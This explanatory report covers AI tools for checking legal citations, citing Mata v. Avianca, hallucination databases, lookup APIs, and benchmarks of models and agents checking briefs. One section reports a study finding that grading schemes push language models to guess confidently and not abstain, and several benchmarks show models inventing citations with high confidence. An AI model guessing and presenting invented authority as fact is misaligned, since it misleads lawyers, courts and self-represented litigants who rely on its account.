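# AI tools that check legal citations and other professional claims

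## What a citation check involves and why AI has made it urgent

A citation checker is a program that examines the sources a document cites. Depending on the tool, it checks whether a source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, whether it supports the statement it is cited for and, in law, whether courts still follow it. Lawyers, law clerks and judges have long done this work by hand, and mostly still do. Demand for software rose after 2022, when professionals began to draft with large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text using patterns learned from existing text. These models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, an error usually called hallucination. The most notorious hallucinations are citations to court cases that don't exist. Similar tools now compare clinical notes with patient records, and the reference lists of scientific papers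 with bibliographic databases, but law has the best-documented failures and the most tests of the tools.

### The parts of a citation

An American court decides a case largely by the decisions that came before it. A lawyer who wants a ruling has to show the judge earlier decisions, or statutes, that call for it, and the citation is how the judge and the opposing lawyer find each one and see whether it really helps. Here is a sentence of the kind a brief might contain, built around a real citation that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, three Princeton researchers, use in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*:

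> Relying on invented opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system." *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 615 (2d Cir. 2024) (quoting *Mata*).

The sentence before the citation states the proposition, the point of law that the citation is meant to support. Part of it is a quotation, so the lawyer is also vouching for the exact words. *Park v. Kim* is the case name, taken from the parties, and "91 F.4th 610" is the reporter citation. Reporters are the published series in which court opinions appear, and this opinion begins on page 610 of volume 91 of the *Federal Reporter*, fourth series. The number 615 is the pinpoint, or pincite, the page where the reader should find the support. The first bracket contains the court, here the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, and the year.

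The last bracket is an explanatory parenthetical, which the lawyer uses here to disclose that the Second Circuit took the words from an earlier case, *Mata v. Avianca*. Other parentheticals begin with "holding that" and summarize the court's decision in a line, which is another claim that may be false. Many opinions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers cite them by a number from a commercial database, such as 2019 WL 1396975. WL stands for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's subscription research service.

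Any of these parts can be wrong while the rest are right, and courts care about even the small ones. In 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pinpoints.

### Why a language model invents citations

A model that answers from memory, without looking anything up, builds text one fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text before it. The format of a citation is easy to learn this way, since a vast number of documents contain two names, a volume number, an abbreviation and a page. It is harder to learn which number goes with which names, because nothing about the names *Park* and *Kim* implies volume 91. The model may not have seen that pairing often enough to retain it, but it can still produce a citation in the right format.

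The way developers train and grade models adds to the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) draws on an argument by Kalai and colleagues that when only right answers earn points, a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes answers "I don't know". To test for this tendency in legal work, Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion with the summary of a cited case's holding blanked out. The models had to choose the true holding from a list or answer that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. All six were small, cheap models with little or no time to reason, so the results are better evidence that models tend to guess than of how often the strongest systems do.

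Without documents to consult, even large models do badly at naming the right legal authority. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models on tasks such as recovering or completing a case citation from memory. The best scored under 7 out of 100, and on the tasks that most resemble research, nearly all the models cited specific but wrong authorities more than 94% of the time. Instructing the models to admit uncertainty prevented some confident fabrications but did not improve accuracy.

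A model also tends to invent more citations when it has learned less about the law in question. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on two data protection laws, in English and Arabic. In both languages, the models answered questions on the European Union's law, the GDPR, almost perfectly but invented most of their citations on the Saudi law. They gave 91% of the invented citations a confidence score of 0.8 or higher, so checking those scores would have exposed few of them.

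### Seven errors and the check each one needs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the fullest list of citation problems, with five types drawn from real court filings. Legal practice adds two more: citing a decision that is no longer good law and leaving out contrary authority.

| Error | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A lookup in a database of cases |
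| Case name mismatch | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | A lookup, then a comparison of the names |
| Incorrect pinpoint | A brief from before the AI era cited page 67 of a Supreme Court opinion where page 68 was right. | The opinion with its official page numbers |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* a line on courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation. The decision does not contain it. | A word-by-word comparison with the opinion |
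| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must prove. The case does not address the point. | A reading of the opinion against the proposition |
| No longer good law | A higher court has since overturned the decision. | A citator, which reports how later courts have treated a case |
| Omitted contrary authority | A binding decision goes against the client, and the brief never mentions it. | A fresh search of the law |

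A citation is fabricated if the case does not exist, and unsupported if the case is real but does not back the proposition. Checking for these two problems takes very different work. Liu and colleagues point out that a database lookup can expose a missing case or a mismatched name, while the other three types they identify require reading the opinion. Misrepresentation also requires judgment, because two lawyers can read the same opinion and disagree about whether it supports a proposition, though they rarely disagree about whether a case exists.

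One citation can carry several errors at once, such as a wrong name and a false quotation. Lexis, the other large American research service, has its own similar list of errors, which leaves out wrong pages. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court decisions as one of four kinds: a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding.

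A citation to an overturned case can pass all five of the Princeton group's tests. The case exists, the name and page match, and the words are there and support the point, but the point is no longer the law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes recent tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The same models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief can also leave out authority that it should cite. American lawyers must disclose a controlling decision that goes directly against them if the other side has not raised it, and a tool that examines only the citations in a brief cannot find one that the brief omits.

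People made citation errors before AI models did. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten typing errors that the authors had missed. One brief cited volume 216 of a reporter for a case in volume 276. An error like that is an annoyance, but the case is real and readers can find it by searching for its name. An invented case can take much more time to check, because readers have to look everywhere it might be before concluding that it doesn't exist.

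### From *Mata v. Avianca* to more than 2,000 decisions

Invented authorities were rare before language models. They became widely known through an injury claim that a passenger, Mata, brought against an airline. Mata's two lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined the pair $5,000 over six fictitious cases (Fortune, 2025), writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A similar ruling in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* came eight days earlier (eDiscovery Today, 2025) but attracted far less attention.

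*Mata* also showed how a fake case can get into the databases people use to check citations. Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an exhibit, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis took in the full text and added links from its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days, according to the UNC Law Library, they had replaced the text with an image. Both services now put a warning on decisions that discuss hallucinated authority and try not to link the fake citations, but they have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation number.

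Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such rulings in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The cases come from dozens of countries, and the United States has been searched most thoroughly.

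With few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The total is therefore a minimum, since it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that the judge did not mention.

Whether the problem is still growing depends on the count used. Liu and colleagues write that filings with hallucinated citations are growing steadily, but they plot a cumulative total, which cannot fall. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 cases logged in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would bring that quarter to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but rulings come some time after the filings they concern, and judges may write about fakes less often as the novelty wears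 off. Even with the decline, more cases were logged for 2026 than for all earlier years combined, about 1,390 compared with 944.

The kinds of error in these cases matter at least as much as the number of cases. When the database stood at 2,203 matters, Demir counted 933, or 42%, in which someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that a lookup does not catch. A lookup also misses false quotations and false statements of law, which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said in February 2026 are now common forms of the problem, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

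### Whether better models remove the problem

Many people expected newer models to stop inventing cases. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default for free users in its day. They gave every model the same 92 drafting tasks, reverse-engineered from real filings that contained hallucinations. In a typical task, the model had to draft an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a poor plaintiff's court fees.

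The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case or if its name and number belonged to different cases. GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

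If errors fell independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the lower rate and a 74% chance at the higher. The newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each, compared with 105 for the GPT-4o release that chose the most obscure cases. A little-known precedent that fits closely may strengthen an argument, but someone has to track it down.

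The count is conservative because it excludes real cases that do not support the propositions they are cited for. It may also run high, since every task came from a filing that had already gone wrong. A more serious limit is that all eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and free defaults were never the strongest systems available.

More recently, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the statute sections they cited. Weaker models invented far more, and proprietary models with a search tool invented close to none. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one invented citation among 20 drops to about 4%. It is uncertain whether this rate carries over to American case law, because a statute book has regular numbering and a limited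 number of sections, while CourtListener alone holds more than 18 million case citations, many of them to decisions that hardly anyone has discussed.

The results for Colombian law are more worrying because researchers also checked whether each source supported the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 15 models and 5,140 citations to numbered legal provisions. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but 45.2% were real and did not support the model's claim. GPT-5.4, the best model, was right 90.3% of the time, while the worst was right 23.1% of the time. An AI judge classified the citations. Three legal reviewers who verified citations one by one agreed with its verdicts on wrong or invented citations in 91% of the answers they examined.

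Better models invent far fewer citations, at least where they know the law well or can search it. They still cite real sources for claims those sources do not support, which is harder for software to detect.

### How to score a checker

A small example is enough to define three measures of how well a checker performs. Suppose a brief contains 100 citations, 10 of them wrong. The checker flags 12 citations, of which eight are wrong and four are correct.

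- **Recall** is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two go through to the judge.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real errors: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of correct citations that the checker wrongly flags: 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but precision is calculated over all flags and the false positive rate over all correct citations. This checker wrongly flags fewer than one in twenty correct citations, yet a third of its flags are mistaken because correct citations are much more common than wrong ones. Researchers often combine recall and precision into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. This checker's F1 score is 73%.

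None of these numbers is informative on its own. A program that flagged all 100 citations would have perfect recall but be useless. The errors also have different consequences: a lawyer can clear a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed error can end up in a court filing. Overall recall is also 80% whether the two missed errors are wrong page numbers or misstated holdings. For that reason, Liu and colleagues also report recall for each type of error when they test checking systems.

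## Whether the cited case exists

Looking up a citation in a database and comparing the case names exposes most invented cases. But no free database holds every American decision, so some real cases also fail the check.

### The lookup step by step

The Free Law Project, which operates CourtListener, runs the best-documented version of this check. Anyone can paste a citation into its free Citation Lookup page and go straight to the case. If someone pastes in a longer passage, the page looks up only the first citation it finds, as Hicks explains. To check a whole brief, a developer has to use the project's API, which lets other programs send text to the service. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* documents how the service works.

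The program first has to find the citations. Eyecite, a tool that the Free Law Project developed with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, scans the text for a volume number, a reporter abbreviation and a page number in sequence. The developers compiled its list of abbreviations by analyzing more than 50 million citations from over two centuries of case law.

Lawyers abbreviate the same reporter in different ways, so the program then converts each citation to a standard form, such as changing "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". A few abbreviations have several meanings. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and the program tries all three.

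Next it searches CourtListener and returns a status code for each citation. If it finds a case, it also returns the case's record, including the name. "Not found" means the citation has a valid form but matches nothing in the database, as with "1 U.S. 200". A different code marks a citation to an unknown reporter, such as "33 Umbrella 422", and another marks a citation that matches more than one case. "1 H. 150", for example, matches both *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* from Ohio and *Fell v. Parke* from Hawaii.

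The API doesn't compare the case names, so the tool that sent the request has to do this last step. If the name on record is close enough to the one in the brief, the tool can mark the citation as verified; otherwise, it should report a mismatch.

CourtListener's citation lookup service looks up at most 60 citations a minute. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it would take about 17 minutes. CourtListener held nearly ten million citations when Lissner (2024) announced the service in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, and it now holds over 18 million. It holds fewer cases than citations because one decision often has several citations. For example, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* is both 558 U.S. 100 and 130 S. Ct. 599.

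None of these steps requires a language model. Fixed rules find and standardize the citation, and the database gives the same answer every time. A model that doesn't look up the case is a poor substitute because it may repeat the error that produced the fake citation. Lissner recalls that the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether it had made things up, and it replied that it had not.

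Language models can still help prepare the text by extracting case names. These names have no fixed format, which makes their beginnings harder to find with simple rules. Liu and colleagues used the API to extract citations and a language model to extract the names. They required the model to copy the brief's exact words so that it could not introduce errors.

### Why a lookup catches most invented cases

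An invented citation passes the check only if its numbers lead to a real case with nearly the same name, which rarely happens by chance. The citations in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* illustrate this. Judge Castel (2023) listed what he found at the citation for the invented *Varghese* opinion and at four citations within that opinion.

| Invented case | Citation | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China South Airlines* | 925 F.3d 1339 | A page inside *A.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 |
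| *Zicherman v. Korean Airlines* | 516 F.3d 1237 | A page inside *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which begins on page 1235 |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean* | 772 F.3d 1278 | A page inside *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, which begins on page 1269 |
| *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* | 738 F.2d 1153 | The first page of *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |
| *Hyatt v. North Central Airlines* | 92 F.3d 1074 | Two brief orders in other cases |

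CourtListener's lookup matches the page on which a case begins, so it should find nothing for *Varghese*, *Zicherman* and *Zaunbrecher*. The citations for *Holliday* and *Hyatt* lead to real decisions, and only the different case names show that the citations are false. Checking the court and year would not have exposed *Holliday*, which was cited as an Eleventh Circuit decision from 1984, because the real case at that citation, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, has the same court and year.

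In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best agents, which are models that work in steps and choose their own searches, flagged every non-existent citation. But this was an easy version of the task. The researchers had created the fakes by citing reporters that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, so a list of reporters is enough to catch them. Such a list would not catch the invented citations in *Mata*, which all named real reporters.

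### How closely the names must match

CiteCheck AI, a commercial product from the legal technology company LawDroid, uses CourtListener's data. A user uploads a brief as a Word or PDF file. The program extracts the citations with OpenAI's GPT models and Google's text-recognition software, looks them up, compares the names and marks each citation green for valid or red for invalid. After five free reports, a subscription costs $25 a month for up to 100 reports or $100 for up to 500.

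Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer who writes the blog LawSites, tried the program soon after its launch, starting with the *Mata* brief. In about 50 seconds it marked all the invented cases invalid, some because it could not find the citation and others because the name did not match. Ambrogi then added a few fake citations to an appellate brief he had once filed. The program caught those too, but it also rejected several citations he knew to be correct.

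CiteCheck reported a mismatch for *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*, 829 F.3d 478, even though CourtListener had the case at that citation. CourtListener spelled out "United States Department of Justice", and CiteCheck scored the two names as 71.7% similar, below the 80% it requires for a match.

Edit distance, a common measure, would give that score. It is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Without punctuation, the name in Ambrogi's brief has 43 characters and the name in the database has 60. Spelling out the abbreviations means inserting 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 17/60, or 71.7%.

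By the same measure, *United States v. Johnson* and *United States v. Jones* are four edits apart. The longer name has 23 characters, so the two are 82.6% similar and would pass as the same case. An 80% threshold therefore rejects a correct name and accepts a wrong one. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. At 70%, the *Detroit Free Press* citation would pass, but so would more wrong names. At 90%, the tool would distinguish Johnson from Jones but flag more correct names that are abbreviated.

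A better solution is to expand the standard abbreviations in both names before comparing them, as Eyecite standardizes reporters. The two versions of *Detroit Free Press* would then be identical. Initials are harder to handle. One brief in the Princeton data cites *FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County*, where the database has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89", and those names score only 64%. A language model could probably match them, and using one here is less risky because the lookup has already found the case and the model only has to compare two names.

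Ambrogi didn't mind the false alarms and said he would rather err on the side of caution. That is reasonable for name mismatches, since the report prints both names and a reader can settle most of them at a glance. A citation missing from the database takes more work to check.

### When "not found" does not mean "does not exist"

Ambrogi's brief also cited real cases that had only a Westlaw number. CiteCheck marked them invalid because the citations were not in CourtListener's database, the same explanation it gave for the cases he had made up. The explanation was accurate both times, but "invalid" was the wrong label for the real cases. The perfect result on the *Mata* brief is therefore less impressive, because two of the invented decisions in that case had Westlaw numbers and CiteCheck would probably have rejected them even if they had been real.

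Such gaps are common. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 different citations from their collection of appellate briefs, all filed before lawyers had ChatGPT. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. At that rate, a free lookup would miss about five citations in a brief with 50 real ones.

The researchers also measured how AI agents respond to a failed lookup, using the 132 correct citations in their test set that were missing from CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it treated a missing record as evidence that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged 10.9% when running the more recent Opus 4.8 model.

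GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it kept searching. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through web searches and broader searches of CourtListener, and left 33 undecided. One of those it confirmed was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. Neither CourtListener nor Google Scholar had that number, but a web search found a document filed in 2014 in a Pennsylvania federal case that cited it. That is good evidence because no chatbot could have invented the citation in 2014. A document from 2025 would be weaker evidence, since its author might have copied a fake.

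Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, because CourtListener may have a decision without listing its Westlaw number. This search can confirm that the case exists, but it does not check the number, so an agent could approve a citation that pairs one case's name with another's Westlaw number, like the *Tinch* citation described earlier.

A lookup can also fail because of how a lawyer writes a citation. After citing a case in full, lawyers switch to a short form, such as "130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two pages of *Mohawk*. The API treated this as a case beginning on page 608 and found nothing, although the opinion was in the database under its first page, 599. The agent had to find the full citation and try again.

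A checker should therefore report "not found" as a separate result and list the sources it searched. Most of the missing citations in the Princeton sample were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, so a failed lookup of a Westlaw number reveals almost nothing about whether the case is real. A failed lookup is a stronger warning when the citation is to a major printed reporter.

Establishing that a case does not exist may require asking the court. Castel found *Varghese* in neither Westlaw nor Lexis, so he also asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the court that had supposedly decided it. The clerk confirmed that no party by that name had been in a case there since at least 2010. The docket number on the fake opinion belonged to another case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. A court assigns a docket number when it opens a case file, so even unpublished decisions can be checked this way.

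These tools do not check many legal authorities. The Free Law Project's API does not look up statutes or law journals, and CiteCheck skips regulations too. A report with only green marks may therefore cover only part of a brief, and models also invent citations to statutes, as the tests on Saudi and Thai law showed. Even GPT-5, working as an agent, never checked some of the 132 missing citations, typically because they had unusual formats or came from sources such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

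### Who controls American case law

Judicial opinions are in the public domain, so anyone may copy them. Publishers can own what they add, such as the headnotes that Westlaw's editors write to summarize a case's points of law. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using 2,243 Westlaw headnotes to train an AI program, the ABA Journal reported. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026. The judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute for Westlaw, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026). The dispute concerns the headnotes, so a free service may still publish the opinions, but it first has to collect them and then link them to the numbers that lawyers cite.

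Federal courts keep their records in the online system PACER. It usually charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 per document, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The $3 limit does not apply to name searches, which someone would use to check whether a case with a certain party exists. Users who run up $30 or less in a quarter pay nothing, and 75% of users fall in this group in a given quarter. Opinions are free to read, so the fees fall mainly on searches, dockets and other filings.

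On January 1, 2027, PACER's price will rise to 12 cents a page for five years, and the quarterly allowance to $40. The money will help pay for a new records system, according to PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026). PACER is cheap for checking a few cases with known docket numbers, but it covers only federal courts, and most American cases begin in state courts.

Commercial services have far more material in one place and charge more for it. Liu and colleagues estimate that providers routinely bill up to $100 per query, citing a county law library's price guide. At that price, resolving the five missing citations in a 50-citation brief could cost $500.

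Checking whether a cited case exists is much easier in Canada. CanLII, a nonprofit maintained by the country's law societies, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage of cases decided since 2001 is generally complete. If a recent Canadian case isn't there, it probably doesn't exist. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write in 2025 that checking a citation takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts cannot reasonably assume that a simple search is enough. Checking by software is harder in Canada, however, because CanLII does not allow automated agents to use the database.

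The tribunal's own decision has the citation 2025 HRTO 2715, which gives the year, an abbreviation for the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario and a serial number. This is called a neutral citation because it does not depend on any publisher's books or database. The *Open Courts Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would give every order and opinion in a new federal records system a citation in this format. The system would also have to let software search the records and download them in bulk. Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill, says people would no longer need a Westlaw account to look up a ruling that a judge cites.

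Anyone could use a free public index to show that a neutral citation was false, but only someone with access to Westlaw can reliably do that for a Westlaw number. Neutral citations still would not stop models from inventing cases. One of the fakes in *Mata* had an Illinois citation of much the same kind, 2013 IL App (1st) 111279-U.

The bill gives the courts five years to build the system, or six if they need more time, and leaves out the Supreme Court and all state courts. A similar bill introduced in 2021 did not become law. Money is one obstacle, since PACER fees brought in $154.1 million in fiscal 2025, according to Fix the Court's *Group letter on the Open Courts Act* (2026). Federal court leaders called earlier proposals potentially "budgetarily infeasible", as reported in Law360's *Fed. Judiciary Asks Lawmakers To Pause 'Free PACER' Bills*. Fix the Court cites experts who think a replacement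 system would cost $10 million to $20 million to build, while the courts' administrative office once put the modernization work at about $180 million.

### Who would benefit from open data

The EFF, a digital rights group that supports the bill, has argued for more than a decade that the public should not have to pay to read the law. People also need that access to check citations. Most known hallucination cases come from people without lawyers, who are also the least likely to have a Westlaw or Lexis subscription. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without providing a way to check citations, these people may give up on AI, or find that hiring a lawyer is cheaper and safer than using it.

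Lack of access is only part of the problem. Courts have found that many people who represent themselves do not know that AI can invent cases, and a free database won't help someone who doesn't think to search it. Many of the lawyers in Charlotin's database presumably had subscriptions and filed fakes anyway. Anyone can already check most citations to printed reporters for free, so open data would help most with the citations that a free lookup cannot resolve now. It would confirm real but obscure cases and expose fakes that have Westlaw numbers, which would most benefit people who cannot pay for a commercial search.

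Companies that sell checking tools argue for larger, curated databases. Counsel Stack's *Citation Verification API* advertises more than 29 million citations, including statutes and regulations as well as cases. That total is hard to compare with CourtListener's 18 million, which counts only case citations. Vaquill, another company, notes that opinions collected from court websites may lack page numbers and parallel citations, and that coverage of trial courts varies.

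These companies have an interest in making free data look inadequate, but the 10% gap in the Princeton sample supports their basic point. Westlaw is the better place to check a Westlaw number. Part of that advantage comes from the numbering itself, and neutral citations would remove that part for new federal decisions. They would not replace the editors' other work, such as recording whether a case is still good law. Until the free collections are more complete, a buyer should follow Black's advice in *Fighting Hallucinations* and find out which case law database a tool relies on.

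## Whether the quotation and the page are right

Once a lookup has found the case, a checker with the opinion's text can compare the brief's quotation with it word by word. This takes no legal judgment and usually no language model. Checking the page number should be just as mechanical if the copy of the opinion shows where the official pages begin and end, but many free copies don't. Language models can attempt both checks, though in tests they often accepted a wrong page.

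### Comparing the quotation with the opinion

The simplest program searches the opinion for the exact text between the quotation marks. If it finds that text, the quotation is right. If it doesn't, the lawyer may have misquoted the case, but there are many innocent explanations.

A decision of the federal appeals court in New York shows two of them. A trial judge had thrown out an investor's lawsuit because he did not hand over documents. Judge Winter (2007), in *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine*, wrote that courts should dismiss a case on this ground only for "'willfulness, bad faith, or any fault' of the deponent" (the person who gives testimony). The inner quotation marks show that the first six words come from an older Supreme Court decision. If a lawyer leaves those marks out, the words are still correct, but the quotation no longer matches the opinion character for character. In the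 free copy on the website Justia, the court's margin line numbers have also run into the text, so "or any fault" has become "or18 any fault" and an exact search fails even for a perfect quotation.

Lawyers and judges also alter quotations openly, which is normal practice. One appellate opinion published by the New York State courts quotes an earlier case with a bracketed "[a]" in place of a different letter, inserts "[before disposition]", and notes that internal quotation marks, an ellipsis and citations were left out. Any one of these changes would cause an exact search to fail.

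Figures from outside law suggest that exact matching can cause many false alarms. In *TenetBench* (2026), an AI judge rated answers against professional codes of ethics and had to quote the words behind each violation it found. An exact search found 62% of its 1,343 quotations in the answers. Of the other 506, 288 differed only in formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 did not occur in the answer at all.

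A better program first strips out line numbers and formatting, makes the spacing and quotation marks uniform, and ignores capitals, since these differences cannot matter. Then it splits the quotation at every bracket and ellipsis and searches for the pieces, which should appear in the same order and close together.

A writer can use an ellipsis to drop the word "not", so a program that allows ellipses should display the omitted words to let the reader see whether they matter. If some pieces of the quotation don't match, the program can find the most similar passage and mark the differences, but it should not use a similarity score to decide whether those differences are acceptable.

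### How one word can change the rule

Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* describes a brief that quoted *Shcherbakovskiy* as requiring "willfulness, bad faith, or any fault of the sanctioned party". Filevine sells legal software, and its AI system, LOIS, includes a citation checker. The court wrote "deponent" where the brief has "sanctioned party". These are often the same person, but they differ when, for example, a company faces dismissal because one of its employees refused to answer questions. Read literally, the court's wording makes the employee's fault enough in that case, while the misquotation requires fault by the company. Filevine calls the substitution "potentially inconsequential" in this brief, which seems fair.

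A federal mortgage law gives borrowers a limited time to sue, counted "from the date of the occurrence of the violation". In *Nai v. National Asset Mortgage USA* (2026), the company's brief quoted this as "the first occurrence". Under the real wording, a lender that breaks the law every year faces a separate deadline for each violation. Adding "first" sets one deadline for all of them, and the company used it to argue that two full tax years of the borrower's claims came too late. The borrower pointed out the error months before the judge demanded an explanation, but the company did not correct it. According to Filevine, the court found the quotation fabricated, and the company's lawyer admitted that the misquotation had changed the statute's plain meaning.

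A similarity score ranks these two examples in the wrong order. By the edit distance measure described earlier, the altered phrase from *Shcherbakovskiy* is 80% similar to the original, and the one from the mortgage law is 89% similar. A checker with an 85% threshold would flag the *Shcherbakovskiy* change, which probably didn't matter, and pass the mortgage law change, which did. The problem is worse with longer quotations, because adding "not" to a 400-character passage changes about 1% of it.

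*Nai* also involved a statute, and many checkers cannot look up statutes. Filevine presents the inserted word as the kind of error LOIS catches, but Legal Tech Monitor reports that LOIS's collection does not yet include statutes. To catch the error, LOIS would have to find the provision quoted in a court opinion.

Sometimes the whole quotation is invented or comes from another source. One filing correctly cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed to it two sentences on lawyers' duty to supervise that do not appear in the opinion. In another case, covered by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a lawyer had to explain why the court should not punish him for erroneous citations. His explanation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* a quotation that appears nowhere in *Mata*. The court searched for it on Google and found it in an article about the case. Comparing the quotation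 with the text of the cited opinion exposes both errors immediately, but finding where a misattributed quotation came from requires a wider search.

Human authors also misquote. In a brief from before the AI era, Liu and colleagues found "so theoretical and broad" where the Supreme Court had written "so abstract and sweeping". To test whether AI agents catch this kind of error, they replaced one or two words of real quotations with synonyms. GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations, Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%, Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 model 72%, and the small model Qwen3-8B 31%.

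These agents could search the text of an opinion, so some of their misses came from how they used the search. In 8% of its runs, GPT-5 found a passage and then searched for it again in slightly different words. When the second search failed, it sometimes treated the quotation as doubtful even though it had already confirmed it. A fixed program that compares the original wording once doesn't have this problem.

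The check also has to come after the last edit. Mealey's reported in *Lawyers Blame Lack Of Review For AI Citation Errors* (2025) that four lawyers told a federal judge they had verified their citations at first but had not properly rechecked them after using AI. Two of the citations ended up with misquoted language.

### Why the page is harder to check

The page numbers in a pinpoint citation belong to a particular reporter. A court first issues its opinion as a separate document with pages numbered from one. A publisher later prints the same text in a bound volume, where the pages break in different places. If another publisher also prints the opinion, that version has its own page breaks. To check a pinpoint, a program needs a copy of the opinion marked with the cited reporter's page breaks.

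Free copies of opinions often lack the reporter's page numbers. The "deponent" sentence is on page 8 of Justia's copy of *Shcherbakovskiy*, but that copy doesn't show which page of the *Federal Reporter* it falls on. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

GPT-5 had this problem with the brief mentioned earlier that cited pages 608-09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. The agent found both quoted phrases in CourtListener's copy of the opinion, but that copy had no page markers. It then searched the web and found a document from a committee on court rules that seemed to place one phrase on page 608 and the other on page 605. The agent confirmed the quotations and left the page undecided. That was the right response to incomplete evidence, but someone with a paginated copy still had to finish the check.

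Liu and colleagues also planted wrong page numbers in real briefs, always choosing a page between the start of the opinion and the correct page, such as 511 for 514. GPT-5 caught 53%, more than any other agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19% and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 only 4%. Claude Code tended not to flag what it could not disprove. This would explain a very low rate where page numbers are missing, although the researchers do not analyze that result.

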